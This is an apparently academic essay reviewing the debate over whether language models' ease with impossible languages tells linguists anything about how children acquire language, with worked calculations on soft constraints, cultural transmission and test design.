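Bowers and Mitchell argue that if a model easily learns a language no child can acquire, it lacks some constraint that children have, however badly it does on other languages. They consider its failures on those languages uninformative because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible kind of data. An algorithm that is good at English therefore has to be bad at something else.

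But the theorems guarantee only that GPT-2 has weaknesses somewhere. They would still hold if it were good at text that scatters related words and bad at text that keeps them together. In fact it has trouble with scattered text, and no community speaks a language like that, so its failures are informative. Bowers and Mitchell are still right that one clear success at learning an impossible language refutes the claim that a model has every constraint children have.

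They also point to the amount of text that models need. A child with the right constraints has fewer grammars to consider and so can learn from less. Wilcox and Newport (2026), in *A promise of LLMs*, a commentary more sympathetic to the models, estimate that large models train on 30 trillion words, 300,000 times the roughly 100 million a person experiences. They add that models trained on human-sized amounts of text still fall short of people. Bowers and Mitchell think that a learner without innate constraints on grammar would, like large language models, find impossible languages easy and need an enormous amount of text.

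Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* that linguists study a system in the mind that builds nested structures of thought, and that strings of words are only its outward form. On their view, a model that has learned to predict strings has not learned what linguists study. They add that children pass through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them do not, and that nothing similar happens when a model trains.

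Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that a learner trained on strings can represent more than strings. Children learn from sound, yet they end up with more than patterns of sound. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models develop differently from children, and treat this as a reason for more research.

### The argument step by step

The two arguments fit together like this:

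1. Children cannot acquire certain languages, however much of them they hear.
2. The altered languages in the experiments are languages of this kind.
3. Language models learn the altered languages about as well as real ones.
4. A good account of how children learn must have trouble with the languages that children cannot acquire.
5. So language models are not a good account of how children learn.
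6. Something that is not a good account of how children learn can tell us nothing about human language.
7. So language models can tell us nothing about human language.

Bowers and Mitchell need only the first five steps. Bolhuis and colleagues need all seven, and step 6 is the weakest. Futrell and Mahowald reject it with an example that another commentator, Resnik, had used against them. In that example, sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echolocation. They argue that a dolphin scientist who could look inside a shark would still learn a lot about hunting, including which parts of the dolphin's method are unnecessary for it.

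### Whether children could learn the altered languages

Nobody can ethically test the first two steps by raising a child on such a language, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from the absence of count-based rules in known languages, brain scans of adults, and the way children form questions.

Wilcox and Newport cite experiments in which children learned small invented languages that broke universals, and changed the languages to fit common patterns. These experiments may be the closest anyone has come to observing children reject a grammar. But the patterns were tendencies, such as harmonic word order, and children do acquire real languages that don't follow them.

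With so little direct evidence, researchers rely partly on theory to label languages as possible or impossible, and their theories differ. Ziv and colleagues treat reliance on nested structure as the core constraint on human language. Mohammadi and colleagues call information locality the best documented constraint separating possible languages from impossible ones. GPT-2 resembles people fairly well by the standard of locality, but there is little sign that it does by the standard of nested structure.

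Full reversal shows how uncertain it can be whether a language is impossible. Ziv and colleagues accept that reversing a sentence does not directly conflict with nested structure. They count the reversed language as impossible because they say it violates universal conditions on the antecedents of words such as "itself". In Chomsky's 1981 theory, which they cite, those conditions depend on structure, not word order. "The dog hurt itself" becomes "itself hurt dog the", but "the dog" is still the subject and "itself" is still the object, so the condition on "itself" seems to hold. If children could acquire reversed English, a model that learned it easily would resemble them in that respect.

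*Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by how well they fit one theory of language. This criticism applies more strongly to the definition Ziv and colleagues use than to Hunter's, which refers only to what a child can acquire. Ziv and colleagues' definition assumes innate linguistic biases, so a model's failure to distinguish the languages it labels impossible from possible ones cannot be evidence for those biases.

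Kallini and Potts suggest starting with undisputed cases, counting every attested language as possible and languages with no predictable structure as impossible. But we learn little from these cases. For example, a model's failure to learn random shuffles is not evidence of any bias, human-like or otherwise. Kallini and Potts acknowledge that impossible languages closer to real ones would probably be more informative, but it is also least certain that those languages are impossible.

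### Learning slowly and not learning at all

Step 3 compares two different things, because linguists claim that children cannot acquire an impossible language at all, while a model only learns a language better or worse. Kallini and Potts list three ways to deal with this. Researchers could set a threshold above which a model counts as having learned a language, redesign models so that they have a threshold of their own, or accept that human learning is also a matter of degree. Kallini and Potts lean towards the last.

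Futrell and Mahowald take a similar view of constraints. They think that the success of neural networks favours soft constraints, which make some grammars less probable, over hard ones, which exclude them. The difference matters a great deal here. Imagine a child choosing between a structure-based and a count-based rule for placing a marker. A hard constraint gives the count-based rule a starting probability of zero, and no evidence can ever raise it. A soft constraint might start it at one in a million. Suppose that each clear sentence the child hears is twice as probable under the count-based rule. After *n* such sentences, the odds in favour of that rule are about:

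odds = 2ⁿ / 1,000,000

After 20 sentences the two rules are about equally probable, and after 30 the count-based rule is roughly 1,000 times more probable. So even a strong soft constraint mostly affects what a learner assumes when the evidence is ambiguous. A child surrounded by a count-based language would very quickly hear 30 clear sentences and learn the rule. If Chomsky is right that children could never learn it, soft constraints of this size cannot explain why.

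Someone who favours soft constraints then needs another reason for the absence of count-based rules. Ziv and colleagues mention one possibility, that cultural transmission amplifies small differences in learning over many generations. A simple calculation gives a sense of how far this can go. Suppose that in each generation 1% of the languages with some disfavoured rule lose it, and 0.1% of the languages without it gain it. The share of languages with the rule settles where losses and gains balance:

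share = gain / (gain + loss) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

A tenfold difference between the rates of loss and gain makes a rule rare but far from absent. For only one language in a thousand to have the rule, the rate of loss would have to be about a thousand times the rate of gain. That could happen if count-based rules almost never arise, whether or not children could learn them. Modest gaps between a model's learning curves could therefore plausibly explain rare orders like Persian's, but they are a much less plausible explanation for why a rule does not exist.

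"Cannot acquire" could also mean that a child who heard an impossible language would turn it into something else. Wilcox and Newport stress that children who hear inconsistent language introduce regularities that were not in it, and that language models often do not.

Standard training works against such changes. Suppose a marker appears in one position 70% of the time and in another 30%. A model that predicts those proportions has an average surprisal of 0.88 bits for the choice of position. If it regularises, as a child might, and gives the more common position 95%, its average surprisal rises to 1.35 bits, so training would push it back to 70%. A model trained only to predict text is therefore a doubtful test of whether a learner would reshape a language, even if its learning curves otherwise looked human.

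### Adults who learn the rules anyway

Futrell and Mahowald also doubt that people can learn only possible languages. They point out that the adults in the 2003 brain-scanning experiment learned the invented Italian rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones. If linguists can still learn about language from those people, then a model's success with an impossible rule does not disqualify it as a source of evidence about language either.

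The adults in Moro's experiment may have learned the count-based rules through general reasoning, as they would solve a puzzle, and a child might not acquire those rules as grammar. The same could be true of models. Moro's evidence was that adults' brains handle count-based rules differently from the rules of real languages, not that adults fail to learn them, and a model's perplexity would not show such a difference.

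Researchers have to look inside models to apply Moro's standard, and the few attempts so far have given no clear answer. Bowers and Mitchell could reply that GPT-2 learns only by adjusting its weights to predict the next token, so it has no separate faculty for solving puzzles. That is plausible for a small model trained from scratch, but less so for a large one that can reason through a problem in writing before it answers.

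### A shared preference and its cause

Other researchers argue in the opposite direction, from a model's similarity to people. According to Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, such an argument needs a learner that has no innate bias specific to language but still prefers what people prefer. If such a learner exists, the preference does not require innate grammar, though children might still have innate grammar and get their preference from it.

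Futrell and Mahowald want to go a little further and use models to suggest what the human cause might be. In conference slides, Futrell (2026) gives an example from vision. Neural networks trained on images develop units that respond to edges, much like cells in the early visual cortex of macaques. The networks don't capture much else about vision, but this similarity helped researchers explain edge detection as a product of the function of vision, the statistics of images and general principles of efficient processing.

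Futrell and Mahowald expect different systems that learn language to tend to converge on the same solutions, because a hard task has few workable ones. They call this the contravariance principle. Resnik doubts that it applies to language, because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems, and a system could solve each in its own way. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning together more than this suggests. Wilcox and Newport object that a learner with 300,000 times as much text as a child faces a different problem, so its solution need not resemble the child's.

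The experiments on word order give some support to both sides. GPT-2 and people may both prefer locality because they process language one word at a time. People and models also prefer the same word orders in the noun phrase, but apparently for different reasons.

A shared preference is therefore a reason to look for a shared cause, but it isn't evidence of one. To get that evidence, researchers have to change the suspected cause in a model and see whether the preference changes too. They can change a model's memory, training text or reading direction, none of which they can change in a child. This is probably the best reason for linguists to use models.

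### Models as stand-ins for theories

Ziv and colleagues describe a different use of models, as proxies for theories in which human learners have few built-in biases. No one has fully spelled out such a theory, but a language model can stand in for one because it was not designed around grammar. If the model matches people, the case for innate constraints becomes weaker, and if it does not, the result counts against the theory it represents.

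Their own result was negative, and they conclude that it provides "no evidence against strong innate biases". That conclusion seems suitably limited. GPT-2's failure removes one argument against innate constraints without providing one for them, because GPT-2 is only one of many learners with few built-in biases. A network with a stack memory, for example, can prefer structure-based rules where ordinary networks don't.

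It is also unclear how few biases the models have. Engineers have kept the designs that work best, judged partly by how well they predict text, so today's transformers may owe some of their biases to language. Futrell and Mahowald still call them domain-general learners, in the sense that their biases do not restrict them to language. Both can be true, but biases that came from language would make a transformer a less neutral stand-in for a theory without linguistic biases.

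Futrell rejects the idea of models as proxies and prefers to call them comparative systems. If GPT-2 is a proxy, its failure on one altered language counts against a whole class of theories. If it is a comparative system, the failure matters mainly once another model succeeds and researchers can work out which difference between the two models explains the results.

### Where to put the blame for a mismatch

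Suppose someone finally ran Hunter's comparison and found that a model learned the count-based rule as easily as the structure-based one. According to step 5, the model would be responsible for this result, but there are other possible causes.

| What could be at fault | What that would mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It lacks a bias that children have | Train other designs, on as much text as a child hears |
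| The linguistic theory | Children could learn the rule, and languages lack it for another reason | Teach children a small invented language that includes the rule |
| The measure | The model has the bias, but perplexity hides it | Test the marker's position, judgements of grammar and generated text |
| The linking hypothesis | What is easy for a model need not be easy for a child | Find out whether the measure predicts difficulty for people on rules they can safely learn |

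Ziv and colleagues blame the model for their negative result, provided that perplexity is a good measure of how easily it learns. The Barcelona group, who are on the same side of the debate, blame the measure in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* and call for a different method. If they are right, perplexity may not meet that condition, and the negative result would be weak evidence about GPT-2's biases. The same doubt would apply to the positive results of Kallini and colleagues, who used the same measure.

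The check on the linguistic theory seems to be the most neglected. In sessions of about an hour, children have already learned small invented languages with mixed word orders, at no risk to their native language. There seems to be no reason not to try teaching them one in which a marker always follows the third word. A short experiment would not show what a child does with a whole language, but it would replace an assumption about children with some evidence.

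### A cycle of tests

Kallini and Potts propose a four-phase programme that repeats the test many times instead of seeking a verdict. Researchers first pick languages that are clearly possible or impossible, then train models on matched pairs of them. Next they study the models' biases and state linking hypotheses about the corresponding human biases. Finally they change the models' design, training text or objective to separate the two kinds of language better, and test again on the matched pairs. Researchers could put Hunter's markers through the same cycle. If GPT-2 showed no preference for the structure-based rule, they could limit its memory or add a stack and test it again.

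Kallini and Potts's main precedent for a useful linking hypothesis is a 2016 study in which researchers trained a network to reproduce the responses of real retinal cells. The link was part of the training because the network's output represented a cell's response. But a language model is trained to reproduce text, and nothing in that training represents how hard a rule is for a child to learn. Kallini and Potts admit that finding informative linking hypotheses is the real challenge.

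The cycle also risks producing a design that matches the labels only by chance. Suppose researchers try 20 useless designs on 12 pairs of languages, and each design favours the possible language half the time. Any one design has about a 2% chance of getting at least ten pairs right, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 32%. Researchers could guard against this by keeping some pairs out of the cycle until they have settled on a design. Kallini and Potts note that a simple classifier could in principle take the model's place. Such a classifier might sort the languages perfectly without learning to speak any of them, so sorting alone would not explain why people cannot acquire some of them.

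They also say that matches and mismatches between models and people are both valuable, and Bowers and Mitchell could fairly ask what result would count against the programme. But results can count against the linking hypotheses if researchers state those hypotheses in advance. Experiments on artificial languages have produced mixed results for the hypothesis that a weaker memory makes a model more human-like, so weak memory is at best part of the link between models and people.
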